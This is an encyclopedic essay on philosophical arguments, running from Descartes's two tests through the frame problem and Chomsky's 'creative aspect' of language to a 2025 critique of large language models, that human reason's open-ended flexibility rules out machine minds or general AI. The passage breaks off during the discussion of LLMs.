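# Arguments from the open-ended flexibility of human reason against machine minds and artificial general intelligence

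## The shared argument and the ideas it relies on

Since the seventeenth century, some philosophers, and more recently some computer scientists and biologists, have used the flexibility of human reason to argue that machines are limited. People respond sensibly to situations that nobody listed beforehand. These authors hold that a machine cannot do this, or almost certainly never will, and so a machine with general intelligence, or with a mind, is impossible or very unlikely. René Descartes published a version of the argument in 1637, and new versions were still appearing in the 2020s. The versions differ considerably in detail but share a structure and rely on the same few ideas from logic and computing.

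The arguments start from people's ability to handle situations they have not prepared for. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984) describes making himself a midnight snack. He suspects there is leftover turkey, mayonnaise and a beer in the fridge, and bread in the breadbox. He fetches a knife, a plate and a glass, makes a sandwich and carries it to his chair. Then he asks what he would have done if he had learned that the turkey was poisoned, the beer explosive, the plate dirty or the knife too fragile to spread mayonnaise. In each case he would have acted differently, without having prepared for it. There is no end to such complications. The turkey might belong to a flatmate, the bread might be mouldy, or the fridge door might wake the baby.

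An ability is open-ended when nobody can list in advance the range of situations it covers. Snack-making, as people do it, is open-ended. An ability is context-sensitive when the right response to the same input changes with the circumstances. The same turkey on the same shelf belongs in a sandwich on most nights, but in the bin if it has been poisoned. A system can be context-sensitive without being open-ended. A thermostat with a night setting responds differently to the same temperature at different hours, but it has only two contexts. Writers in this tradition are impressed by the combination, a sensitivity to contexts that nobody can list in full. Dennett contrasts this with the Sphex wasp, which repeats a fixed routine of checking its burrow until it collapses.

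From this starting point the arguments run in three steps:

1. Human reason copes with a range of contexts that nobody can list in advance.
2. Machines of kind K cannot do so.
3. So no machine of kind K has general intelligence (or, in some versions, a mind).

Step 3 does not quite follow from steps 1 and 2, which show only that people can do something that K machines cannot. The conclusion also needs the premise that general intelligence or a mind requires this ability. This premise is close to true by definition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can handle about the whole range of intellectual tasks that people handle, but it is a substantial claim about minds. A dog copes with far fewer contexts than an adult human, and few people now would conclude from this that it has no mind.

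Step 1 also limits what K can be. If human beings are machines of kind K, then step 1 is a counterexample to step 2, so every author has to place people outside K. Descartes could do this by making reason immaterial, though Dennett complains that dualists escape the problem only by declining to say how the immaterial mind copes. An author who thinks that brains are physical has to find some other difference between a brain and a K machine. "Copes" also should not mean "never errs", because a machine should not have to meet a higher standard than people do. Dennett points out that intelligent people walk through the moving of a piano in advance and still run into a foreseeable obstacle.

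### Where the versions differ

Much of the disagreement between versions is about K. In the narrowest reading, K covers only special-purpose devices, which produce suitable behaviour within one restricted kind of task, and collections of such devices. Wheeler (2008) argues in *God's Machines* that Descartes had this reading in mind. Twentieth-century critics of artificial intelligence (AI), above all Hubert Dreyfus, targeted programs that apply explicit rules to stored descriptions of the world. Other authors include any computer, and in the 2020s Iris van Rooij and colleagues direct their argument at machines that learn their behaviour from data. A sound argument about special-purpose devices could have no bearing on a general-purpose computer such as a laptop. A wider K makes the conclusion more informative but step 2 harder to support.

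The word "cannot" in these arguments can also vary in strength. It may mean that success is unlikely, given what anyone has managed so far. It may mean that success is infeasible, because the machine is logically possible but would need more parts, time or effort than anyone could supply. Descartes's phrase, in the translation Wheeler uses, is "for all practical purposes impossible", which sounds like a claim of infeasibility. Or "cannot" may mean that success is impossible in principle. Different evidence is relevant to each claim. A run of engineering successes ought to lower confidence in the claim that success is unlikely, while a claim of infeasibility depends on estimates of the resources needed, and a claim of impossibility in principle needs something like a proof.

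Authors also draw different conclusions. Some conclude only that the machine's behaviour will sooner or later reveal that it is a machine. Others conclude that it lacks intelligence, or that it lacks consciousness, meaning subjective experience. A machine that behaved flexibly in every context anyone tried would seriously weaken the claim about behaviour but do little to settle whether it is conscious. Likewise, a machine's failure in an unfamiliar kitchen is not, without further argument, evidence that it feels nothing.

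Two better-known arguments against machine minds fall outside this family. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs the reasoning of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose. They start from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system containing a moderate amount of arithmetic leaves some true sentence unprovable, and argue that people can see the truth of such sentences where a machine cannot prove them. Their argument concerns mathematics rather than the variety of everyday situations. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions for handling symbols he cannot read. Searle grants that the program can converse convincingly, which step 2 would deny, but argues that it still understands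 nothing.

### Computation and the universal machine

The theory of computation shows that one somewhat intuitive argument for step 2 does not establish its conclusion. The argument is that a machine has finitely many parts and follows fixed rules, while the contexts of human life have no limit, so the machine must eventually run out of responses.

A computation is the step-by-step handling of symbols according to fixed rules. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explains this through the human "computer", a person whose job is to calculate. This person follows fixed rules from a book, may not deviate from them, and has an unlimited supply of paper. In a digital computer, a store of information replaces the paper and the rulebook, an executive unit carries out the individual operations, and a control makes sure the machine follows the instructions in the right order.

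The instructions that matter most here are those that send control back to an earlier instruction until some condition holds. Turing's analogy is a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning to see whether her shoes are ready. Instead of asking him each day, she could cover any number of mornings with one notice in the hall, which tells him to call for the shoes and to destroy the notice once he has them.

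Turing had described an abstract version of such a device in 1936. *Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) presents it as a machine with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table fixes what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. One very small example has two rules and alternates between two states, writing 0 in the first and 1 in the second and moving right each time. On a blank tape, it prints 010101 and so on without end.

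That machine does not respond to anything, so it is a poor model of reason. De Mol's adding machine is more to the point. It represents the number *n* as a row of *n* + 1 strokes, so that 3 is four strokes and 4 is five, with a gap between the rows. The machine erases the leftmost stroke, travels right until it reaches the gap and fills it with a stroke, then returns to the left end and erases one more. For 3 + 4 it starts with nine strokes and finishes with eight, which is the code for 7. In general:

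$$(n+1) + (m+1) - 1 + 1 - 1 = (n+m) + 1$$

The table's six rules give the right answer for every pair of whole numbers, including pairs nobody has ever written down. So a fixed mechanism can give different, correct responses to an unlimited range of inputs that nobody listed for it.

The adder accepts unlimited inputs but performs only one task. Turing's universal machine is a single device that can carry out any computation, given the right program. Its tape holds the table of another machine, written as a string of symbols, next to a record of that machine's present condition: the contents of its tape, the position of its head and its state. The universal machine searches the written table for the rule that matches the present condition, writes a new record with the change made, and begins again. Its own table never changes, but it does a different job when given a different description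 on its tape. Turing concluded that, speed aside, nobody needs to design different machines for different computing tasks, since one suitably programmed digital computer can do them all.

Real computers have finite memory, but this helps the quick argument less than one might expect, because nobody could list everything that even an early computer might do. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states, or roughly a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros.

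An argument about special-purpose mechanisms therefore does not apply to computers without a further premise. Universality guarantees that a computer can run any program, but not that some program can cope with life as people do, or that anyone could find such a program. Turing's proviso about speed is also a major qualification. De Mol notes that some computable functions may need more memory than could be built from all the atoms in the universe, and that for other functions no Turing machine exists at all. Someone who wants to defend step 2 for computers in general has to argue from one of these limits.

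### The frame problem

The best-known reason to doubt that a program could handle everyday situations came from AI research. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic so that a machine could prove what would result from its actions. In one example, they could not prove that a telephone caller would get through until they added the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

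The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case. Suppose a machine has two rules: after someone paints an object a colour, it has that colour, and after someone moves an object to a place, it is in that place. Someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. The two rules do not determine its final colour, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious solution is to add "frame axioms", which state what each action leaves unchanged. With *M* actions and *N* properties, that takes almost *M* × *N* axioms, so a modest world of 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000 axioms stating obvious facts.

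The narrow frame problem is how to represent what an action does not change without writing it all down. Solving it requires a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule has an open-ended set of exceptions (moving an object does change its colour if it ends up in a pot of paint). Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel earlier conclusions. This took years and produced some embarrassing failures, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

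Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for the broader question of how a system finds what is relevant to its situation without examining everything it knows. This broader sense is the one that matters for step 2. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" are sensitive to context-dependent relevance. The standard illustration is Dennett's story about three robots.

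The first robot, R1, has a spare battery in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but when planning it did not infer that the bomb would come out with the battery. The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. The next model, R2D1, tags each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

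R2D1 shows that sorting everything by relevance takes as long as considering everything, so a robot has to leave most of what it knows unexamined, and it has to leave the right part. More knowledge would not help. Dennett imagines R1D1 with correct probabilities for every effect of its actions, such as 0.5 that the door will open outwards, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when it moves. The robot would still have to find the one figure that matters before the bomb explodes. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is just the old problem of induction, the problem of what to believe about the future on present evidence.

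Faster retrieval is part of the answer. A search engine can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, somebody had to supply those two words, and the puzzle is how a system could work out for itself that bananas and mandolins are relevant to its task. What is relevant also depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard instead, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now bare. A programmer could write rules for what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then need a way to recognise the context, which Dreyfus thought led to a regress.

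Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank pursued a different approach in the 1970s and early 1980s, which was to give the machine a stock of stereotyped situations and the expectations that go with each. Dennett grants that such programs did well when events fit the stereotypes. When events did not fit, the programs recovered badly, and a designer had to add a provision for the new case. He describes the method as an attempt to solve in advance the frame problems the machine is likely to meet. That looks like the wrong strategy for an open-ended ability, since it depends on someone having listed the situations.

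All this supports step 2 quite strongly for programs that reason over stored, sentence-like descriptions, at least for the claim that nobody knew how to make them find what is relevant in time. The case is weaker for other machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the problem's philosophical importance to the assumption that thinking consists of computation over such descriptions, although some authors have argued that the problem also arises for connectionist systems, which are networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. The problem also concerns people, who mostly do find what is relevant in time. If brains are physical, some physical process accomplishes this. Dennett offers no solution, but he calls the frame problem everyone's problem and compares it to working out from an armchair that a conjuring trick is impossible, just after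 watching someone perform it.

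## Descartes's two tests for telling a person from a machine

The earliest argument in this family takes up about a page near the end of Part V of Descartes's *Discourse on the Method*. It follows his summary of a treatise on nature and the human body that he had decided not to publish. In much of that summary, he praises mechanism. He writes that the heart's motion follows from the arrangement of its parts as necessarily as a clock's does, and that the body as a whole is a machine made by God, far better arranged than anything people could invent. He claims that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape from a real ape. But two "most certain tests" would expose a machine in human form, however well it imitated people.

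Commentators call one of these the language test. Descartes accepts that a machine could utter words that suit what is happening to it. It might ask what someone wants when they touch it in one place, and cry out that it is hurt when they touch it in another. But he argues that it could never arrange words in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people say to it, which even the dullest person can do.

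The other test concerns action. Descartes says such machines might do many things as well as people do, or better, but would fail at others, and these failures would show that they acted from the arrangement of their organs and not from knowledge. He argues that reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas an organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He concludes that it is "morally impossible" for a machine to contain enough different organs to act in every situation in life as reason enables people to.

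Descartes then applies both tests to animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot hold a conversation, while people born deaf and mute, who lack the use of the normal organs of speech, invent their own signs. He concludes that animals lack reason, not the right organs. (Whether he also denied them any experience is a separate dispute.) He answers the objection that some animals outdo people at certain tasks by pointing out that a clock keeps better time than any person. If outdoing people at one task were a sign of mind, animals would have more mind than people and would outdo them at everything. Massey, in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, calls this the "critical" version of the action test. Under this version, excellence at a single task is no evidence of reason, and is evidence against it when combined with helplessness at other tasks.

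### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People, by using reason, act suitably in all the occurrences of life.
2. A machine acts only through the arrangement of its organs, and each kind of action needs its own arrangement.
3. The occurrences of life call for more kinds of action than any one machine could have arrangements for.
4. So any machine will sooner or later act unsuitably where a person would not.

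Descartes also concludes that the rational soul in people cannot come from matter, so God must have created it separately. His conclusion follows only if the human body is a machine that needs an organ for each action, which he believed. A materialist, who counts people as machines too, has to reject premise 2 or premise 3.

Much therefore depends on what Descartes took a machine to be. Wheeler finds three senses of the word in his writings. In the broadest, a machine is any material system that runs on blind physical causes, including the whole physical universe. In a richer sense, a machine is a material system that can also work well or badly. A broken clock still obeys the laws of physics, so we can call it broken only by reference to its function, which is to tell the time. Hearts and stomachs are machines in this sense too. In the narrowest sense, a machine must also be a special-purpose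 mechanism or an integrated collection of such mechanisms. Wheeler thinks Descartes took every actual machine with a function to be of this narrow kind but allowed that a different kind was conceivable.

Descartes thought that even a special-purpose machine could change its responses with experience. In his physiology, fibres run from the sense organs to the brain, where they open pores and release "animal spirits", a fine vapour that flows down the nerves and moves the muscles. The flow can reshape the brain tissue around it, so that the same stimulus has a different effect next time. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, cites a letter of 1630 in which Descartes says that a dog whipped five or six times to the sound of a violin would howl and run away when it next heard the music. Descartes regarded this as pure mechanism. He also thought that hunger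 could make the body look for food without the mind, although in people reason may then revise what the body has begun. Wheeler concludes that Descartes's machine is not just a look-up table, a finite list that pairs each input with a stored response. A look-up table is the simplest special-purpose mechanism, and Descartes meant his argument to cover more sophisticated ones as well.

### What the tests are tests of

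Readers disagree about whether the two tests rest on a single argument. Bernard Williams found two separate human abilities in the passage, an endlessly productive use of language and great flexibility in action, both beyond any machine. Wheeler treats the language test as a special case of the action test, since talking is one of the many things people do. As evidence, he notes that Descartes mentions only action, not language, when explaining why machines fall short.

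Williams's reading has some support. In the translation that Wheeler uses, Descartes calls it "not conceivable" that a machine should give meaningful answers, but only impossible "for all practical purposes" that it should have enough organs for the whole of life, and the claim about language sounds stronger. Descartes also singles out language in a letter of 1646, which Newman quotes. He writes that the only outward behaviour that can assure an observer that a body contains a thinking soul is the use of words or other signs that bear on some topic without expressing a passion. Still, Wheeler's reading seems to explain more of the *Discourse*. If the point about organs does not apply to speech, Descartes gives no reason in the *Discourse* why a machine could not arrange its words flexibly. Géraud de Cordemoy and, three centuries later, Noam Chomsky made the use of language a separate argument.

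The action test is traditionally interpreted as checking whether an agent is acting on principles. In *The Cartesian Test for Automatism*, Erion (2001) argues that it is better understood as a test of common sense. This reading fits the remark about the clock and the phrase "all the occurrences of life", which suggests everyday situations more than feats of skill. Erion also thinks that, read this way, Descartes's test is stronger than Turing's, in which a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation, and he recommends it to AI researchers as a guide.

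Descartes's language test resembles Turing's test and may have influenced it. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, argues from Turing's personal papers that Turing knew about the language test before he wrote his 1950 article. In Abramson's view, both men offered their tests as nearly certain evidence of an inner cause of thinking, but they disagreed about what that cause was.

Newman departs further from the usual reading. He holds that Descartes meant both tests only to expose machines, never to certify the presence of reason. Suppose that some impressive behaviour does come from reason. Since reason is a universal instrument, the creature should then adapt when circumstances change. If an experimenter changes the circumstances and the creature fails to adapt, the supposition is rejected. Newman's example is again the *Sphex* wasp, which leaves a paralysed cricket at the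 entrance to its burrow while it checks inside. The routine looks thoughtful, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again. On one occasion it did so forty times.

On the usual reading, a machine that spoke and acted sensibly in every situation anyone tried would refute Descartes. On Newman's reading, it would only be a machine that nobody had yet exposed, and he thinks Descartes could accept that some machines are too complex for people ever to expose. This protects Descartes from refutation but makes his claim much weaker. The letter of 1646 is a difficulty for Newman, because in it Descartes seems to accept language as positive proof of a soul. Newman replies that the letter is too brief to settle the matter, since Descartes does not say which machines he has in mind or how much ordinary human talk would qualify.

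### "Morally impossible"

The strength of the argument depends on the phrase "morally impossible", a literal translation of the French *moralement impossible*. Cottingham (1992), in *The Cambridge Companion to Descartes*, explains it through a later book, the *Principles of Philosophy*, where Descartes describes moral certainty as certainty that is good enough for the conduct of life. People have this certainty about things they never normally doubt, though they know that, absolutely speaking, these things could be false. Someone who has never visited Rome, for example, is morally certain that it exists. On this reading, something is morally impossible if it is impossible for all practical purposes, and Descartes presents his conclusion as overwhelmingly probable. Wheeler agrees and calls it a "scientifically informed empirical bet", which later science could prove wrong.

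Cottingham thinks that the bet was at least partly about the number and size of the parts. Descartes was an enthusiastic dissector who believed he had found simple pushing and pulling in the nerves and brain, like that in levers and pumps. He could not imagine the brain holding enough of these mechanisms to produce conversation. Cottingham doubts that this view could survive the discovery of the fine structure of the cerebral cortex, which he says has more than ten billion neural connections (low by present estimates). He adds that Descartes's own physics should have made him more cautious. Descartes explained gravity by particles of "subtle matter" far smaller than particles of air and undetectable by the senses, so he had little reason to think that the brain lacked room for enough parts.

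Newman draws the opposite conclusion from the same physics. Because Descartes did not believe in atoms, he set no lower limit on the size of a part, so he probably did not think that machines in general would run out of room. Newman therefore takes the impossibility to apply only to a machine with human anatomy, which has to do everything with two legs, two hands and a human way of making sounds. On his reading, God could build a more complex machine that did better. He cites Descartes's remark in the *Treatise on Man* that a machine made by God might be capable of more movements than he could imagine. The wording of the *Discourse* is evidence against this reading, at least in the older English translation, where Descartes denies that there could be enough organs "in any machine". Gordon Baker and Katherine Morris have defended a different reading of the phrase, which Wheeler notes but does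 not adopt. Cottingham's reading is more natural and has the advantage of relying on Descartes's own account of moral certainty.

### Counting responses

Some arithmetic shows why the bet might have looked safe. Suppose that a device stores one response for each situation, and that a situation is nothing more than a pattern of yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining, whether someone is asleep next door and whether the turkey is poisoned. Every extra feature doubles the number of situations. With 40 features the device needs

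$$2^{40} = 1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776$$

entries, or about 1.1 trillion. A person writing one entry per second without a break would need almost 35,000 years. Storage would not be a problem today, since 1.1 trillion entries of one byte each fit on an ordinary disk. But 40 features make a very thin description of a kitchen. With 300 features the device would need about 2 × 10^90 entries, and the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Against a device like this, Descartes wins easily.

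The count has no force against a mechanism that generalises, meaning one that applies the same operation to many different situations. Suppose that the device instead gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and acts if the total exceeds some threshold *t*:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{40}x_{40} > t$$

Here each *x* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The device stores 41 numbers (40 weights and the threshold), which determine its response to all 1.1 trillion situations, including those its builder never thought of. Similarly, a Turing machine's six rules for adding whole numbers determine its answer to every sum. Neither machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each response, so premise 2 is false as a claim about machines in general.

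A mechanism that responds to every situation need not respond suitably. There are 2^(2^40) ways to assign "act" or "do not act" to the 2^40 situations, but only 2^*n* designs can be written in *n* binary digits, so almost all of the assignments have no description much shorter than the full table. A compact mechanism can therefore act sensibly in every situation only if sensible conduct follows patterns that the mechanism can capture. A defender of Descartes might deny that it follows such patterns, but that would be a new premise, which counting situations could not establish.

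Cottingham makes a related point with chess computers, which respond appropriately to an indefinite range of moves, often in ways their programmers could not predict. They are a good counterexample to the idea that a machine needs a separate organ for each action, but a weaker answer to the action test, because a machine that plays only chess is still a special-purpose mechanism, and Descartes had already granted that a clock can outperform people at one task.

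### La Mettrie's reply

The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie answered Descartes in *Machine Man*, published anonymously in Leiden in late 1747. He agreed that animals are machines and said the same of people. He credited Descartes with proving that animals are machines, and suspected that Descartes had claimed humans have a separate soul only to get the doctrine past the theologians. In his view, a human being differs from an ape as one of Christiaan Huygens's planetary clocks differs from a watch, by having more wheels and springs. The inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had already built a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck. La Mettrie thought a mechanical man that could talk would take more skill, but he no longer considered it impossible for "another Prometheus" to build one.

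Gunderson (1964), in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, And Machines*, mentions this forecast together with La Mettrie's suggestion that someone might teach an ape to speak. La Mettrie would choose a young ape with an intelligent face and have it taught by the methods that Johann Conrad Amman had used with deaf pupils. Descartes could not believe that the best ape or parrot would speak less well than the most stupid child unless its soul were wholly different in nature from ours. La Mettrie answered that apes might simply have defective speech organs and no schooling.

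La Mettrie's "more wheels and more springs" is a weak reply to the argument about organs. Descartes had said that no practicable number of organs would be enough, and La Mettrie had no design to show that some number would be. His evidence that reasoning depends on the body is better. Opium, fever, hunger and lack of sleep all disturb people's judgement, as one would expect if the brain does the reasoning. Descartes could allow for some of this, because he held that the soul is closely joined to the body and not merely lodged in it like a pilot in a ship. But he would still have to explain what the soul contributes to reasoning if a drug can so easily take it away. Cottingham sees La Mettrie's conclusion as the natural end of Descartes's own programme, because Descartes had already used the nerves to explain much of what was traditionally attributed to the soul, and someone was bound to explain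 the rest the same way.

### Wheeler's dilemma

The digital computer supplied the kind of design La Mettrie lacked, because a universal machine needs only a new program for each new job, not a new organ. This suggests a reply, which Wheeler takes seriously, that people have general-purpose reason, as Descartes thought, but a machine can have it too. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, was an attempt at such a machine. It used the same procedure for different goals, comparing the current state of the world with the goal and planning steps to reduce the difference. Wheeler puts neural networks that rely on a few all-purpose learning methods in the same category. Descartes never considered such machines because he thought of any machine as a collection of special-purpose mechanisms.

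Wheeler rejects the reply because of the frame problem. A general-purpose reasoner is general because it has free access to an enormous store of information, but that access also gives it too much to search. Wheeler adds, following Terence Horgan and John Tienson, that the machine cannot retrieve an item first and judge its relevance afterwards, because it would keep retrieving irrelevant items without end. Yet it is hard to see how it could judge the relevance of an item it has not retrieved.

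Special-purpose mechanisms escape this difficulty. Wheeler's example is Barbara Webb's robot model of the female cricket, which finds a mate by moving towards the male's song. Her eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the sound, so she only has to keep turning to that side. The two nerve cells that connect her ears to her movements are tuned to the rhythm of the right song. Sounds with the wrong rhythm don't steer her, so she never has to sort relevant sounds from irrelevant ones. But this mechanism can only find a mate, and anyone who hopes to reach human flexibility by adding one such mechanism after another faces Descartes's problem of too many organs again.

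Wheeler draws a dilemma from this. If engineers mechanise general-purpose reason, they run into the frame problem, but if they don't, nobody has a mechanical explanation of how people can be so flexible.

Wheeler considers weakening the first premise as a way out. In the standard English translation, reason is of use in "all kinds of situations", which in ordinary English can mean many different situations rather than every one. Human reason might then be a collection of specialised tricks with gaps between them. The wording is weak evidence for this reading, since Massey's translation has "in all situations", but the idea still deserves an answer. Wheeler replies that people also switch quickly and smoothly between contexts, so something has to select the right trick at the right moment. If that something is a general-purpose reasoner surveying the options, the frame problem returns.

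The dilemma is weaker than it looks. One half rests on the lack of a mechanical explanation. That lack reflects the current state of research, so it supports a claim about what is likely more than one about what is possible. The other half assumes that a general-purpose reasoner must search a store of separate items. The device with 41 numbers does not search, because it applies all its weights at once in every situation. It is much too simple to run a kitchen, but it shows that a mechanism can handle a vast range of cases without searching a list.

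Wheeler also looks to networks for a solution, but to a more unusual kind. In a standard artificial neural network, each unit excites or inhibits the units to which it is connected. In a GasNet, which Phil Husbands and colleagues described in 1998, units can also release a simulated gas that spreads through the surrounding region and changes how the units there respond. Signals trigger the gas, which in turn alters the signals, so a very small network can reorganise itself as it runs. Preliminary analysis suggested that some of these networks sometimes work as separate modules and sometimes as an undivided whole. Researchers produced them by artificial evolution, which repeatedly selects and varies the more successful designs, and used them to control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks. Wheeler conjectures that this sort of plasticity, tuned by selection or learning, allows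 people to move between contexts without a central reasoner to choose for them.

Wheeler admits that the proposal is incomplete. There was good evidence that the gas could move a network from one phase of a task to the next. But when the context changes, a system usually has to work out anew what the task is, and Wheeler knew of no experiment that conclusively showed a GasNet doing that. He calls the idea his own empirical bet against Descartes's, and in 2008 he concluded that Descartes's challenge "remains essentially unanswered".

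## The creative use of language: from Cordemoy to Chomsky and the debate over LLMs

Descartes gave the language test only a few sentences, and if Wheeler is right, it was a special case of his argument about organs. Géraud de Cordemoy, a Paris lawyer and follower of Descartes, made it an argument of its own. In *A Philosophical Discourse Concerning Speech, Conformable to the Cartesian Principles*, Cordemoy (1668) starts by pretending not to know whether anyone else has a mind. He sees bodies like his own and decides to attribute souls to them only if they do something that the arrangement of their organs cannot explain.

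Cordemoy doesn't count eating, sleeping or moving out of the cold as evidence of a soul, because he thinks his own body does these things without his soul's help. He doesn't count uttering words either, since rocks echo words and parrots repeat what people have drilled into them, in the order they heard it. He also imagines an engine that speaks by blowing air through pipes. The pipes would open in a fixed order, so the same word would always follow the first. But the words he hears from people "have almost never the same sequel".

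For Cordemoy, to speak is to give signs of one's thoughts. Some signs are natural, such as a cry of pain, while others depend on agreement. He notices that he and another person can agree to change a word's meaning so that only they understand it, and he thinks this takes reason. He then describes what would convince him that a body has a mind. Its signs would have no bearing on its bodily state or survival. They would fit the signs he had made and give him new ideas related to what he was already thinking about. Its signs and his would also be closely connected over the course of an exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Géraud de Cordemoy* quotes a scholar who judges that Cordemoy developed Descartes's point about animals and speech so fully that later authors seem to have considered it settled.

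Cordemoy's engine is a poor model of a computer, because a computer need not produce its words in a settled order. A present-day chatbot also seems to do most of what he asks for. If told that "cat" means "umbrella", it will use the word that way for the rest of the conversation, and it can suggest a relevant idea that the user had not considered. Cordemoy would not have to conclude that it has a soul, since he infers one only where a mechanism cannot explain the behaviour. But his signs are then good evidence of a mind only if no mechanism could produce them, a claim he supported with the examples of pipes, echoes and parrots.

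### Chomsky's three conditions

The linguist Noam Chomsky revived the argument in the 1960s. *Creative aspect of language use*, a chapter of his *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), acknowledges that Descartes made only "scant reference to language", but Chomsky thought those few observations were central to Descartes's view of people. In *Persistent Topics in Linguistic Theory*, Chomsky calls ordinary speech "creative" because it is unbounded and free from control by stimuli, not because it shows poetic skill or talent. Elsewhere he adds that speech is nonetheless appropriate to the circumstances.

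Unboundedness means there is no fixed list of things a speaker can say. "My flatmate's turkey has outlasted two prime ministers" is probably a new sentence, but an English speaker understands it at once. The claim is about what people can say, not how often they say something new, so it is consistent with their using many stock phrases.

Stimulus-freedom means that a speaker's surroundings do not fix what they say. Chomsky had argued for this in 1959 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain speech as responses controlled by stimuli. Someone looking at a red chair might say "red" or "chair". Skinner could attribute the first response to the chair's colour and the second to some other property. Chomsky objected that the psychologist picks out the stimulus only after hearing the response, so the theory predicts nothing. Someone looking at the chair might also talk about something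 else, such as a grandmother or a planet without chairs.

Appropriateness means that a remark suits the situation and that other people can recognise this. If a friend who knows the fridge door is broken asks how dinner went, "The fridge won" is a suitable answer, though the question did not determine it. Chomsky says that listeners might have reacted in similar ways themselves, and that the remark evokes thoughts in them that correspond to the speaker's. He calls appropriateness an "obscure" relation and offers no theory of it.

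Each condition is easy for a machine to meet if it can ignore the others. De Mol's adding machine gives an unlimited range of answers, all of them correct, but the input determines each one. A program that strings words together at random produces unbounded output that doesn't depend on its surroundings, but the output is nonsense. A phrasebook contains suitable remarks, but only a limited number. Chomsky's followers therefore require all three conditions at once. Stimulus-freedom is meant to exclude a determined process, and appropriateness to exclude a random one.

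This leaves out a large class of processes in between. Write *P*(*u* | *s*) for the probability that a speaker makes remark *u* in situation *s*. If the situation fully determines speech, then in each situation one remark has probability 1. If speech has no connection with the situation, then

$$P(u \mid s) = P(u)$$

for every remark and every situation. Now suppose that a woman who is asked about a film has a 40% chance of saying that it was too long, a 35% chance of saying that she loved it and a 25% chance of saying that it reminded her of her aunt. If someone asks her the way to the station instead, all three remarks become very unlikely. Her speech fits neither extreme, but nothing in the description prevents a mechanism from producing it. The probabilities would not explain why her remarks make sense, which is what Chomsky thinks is missing. They do show that someone can rule out both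 a fixed response and a random one without ruling out mechanism.

### What the theory of computation left unexplained

Descartes and Cordemoy had no account of how a finite body could produce unlimited speech, but the theory of computation later supplied one. In a toy grammar, for example, "it rained" is a sentence, and putting "Ann says that" or "Ben says that" in front of any sentence makes another sentence. Making *k* such additions gives 2^*k* possible sentences, so ten additions give 1,024, and there is no limit on *k*. Chomsky proposed that the human brain has a far richer system of this kind, the language faculty, and that linguists could study it as a computational system.

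The toy grammar allows "Ben says that Ann says that it rained", but it does not determine when or why anyone would say this. Chomsky therefore separated competence, the system that makes the sentences available, from performance, what people do with that system. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, explains that this divided Descartes's problem in two. Linguists could study competence, but the use of the system, in Chomsky's words, "remains a mystery". Chomsky suspects it may stay one, because humans may not have the kind of mind that could solve it.

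He holds that stimulus control does not explain human speech, and that there is little reason to think normal behaviour is caused "in any known sense of the term". He also cites with approval Descartes's view that a machine is impelled to act, whereas a person is often only inclined to. But he does not prove that no machine could use language as people do, and his doubts about explaining human speech do not imply this. People might build a system that uses language creatively without understanding how it does so, especially if it learns its behaviour from data.

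Chomsky also departs from Descartes on what creative speech reveals. Descartes thought it revealed reason, an instrument for every occasion. In *Cartesian Linguistics*, Chomsky describes the capacity behind creative speech as specific to our species and says that it cannot be "related to general intelligence". If he is right, showing that a machine lacks this capacity would not show that it lacks general intelligence.

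### Carchidi's case against LLMs

In *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* (2025), Vincent Carchidi, an independent researcher in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, argues that large language models (LLMs) fail all three conditions. LLMs are neural networks trained to predict text, and they underlie most current general-purpose AI systems.

He describes LLMs as stimulus-controlled. An LLM produces an output whenever it receives an input, unless instructed not to. Its programming and the prompt determine the operation it carries out, which it does not alter. In the 2024 paper, he adds that an LLM does not decide to stay silent or start a conversation.

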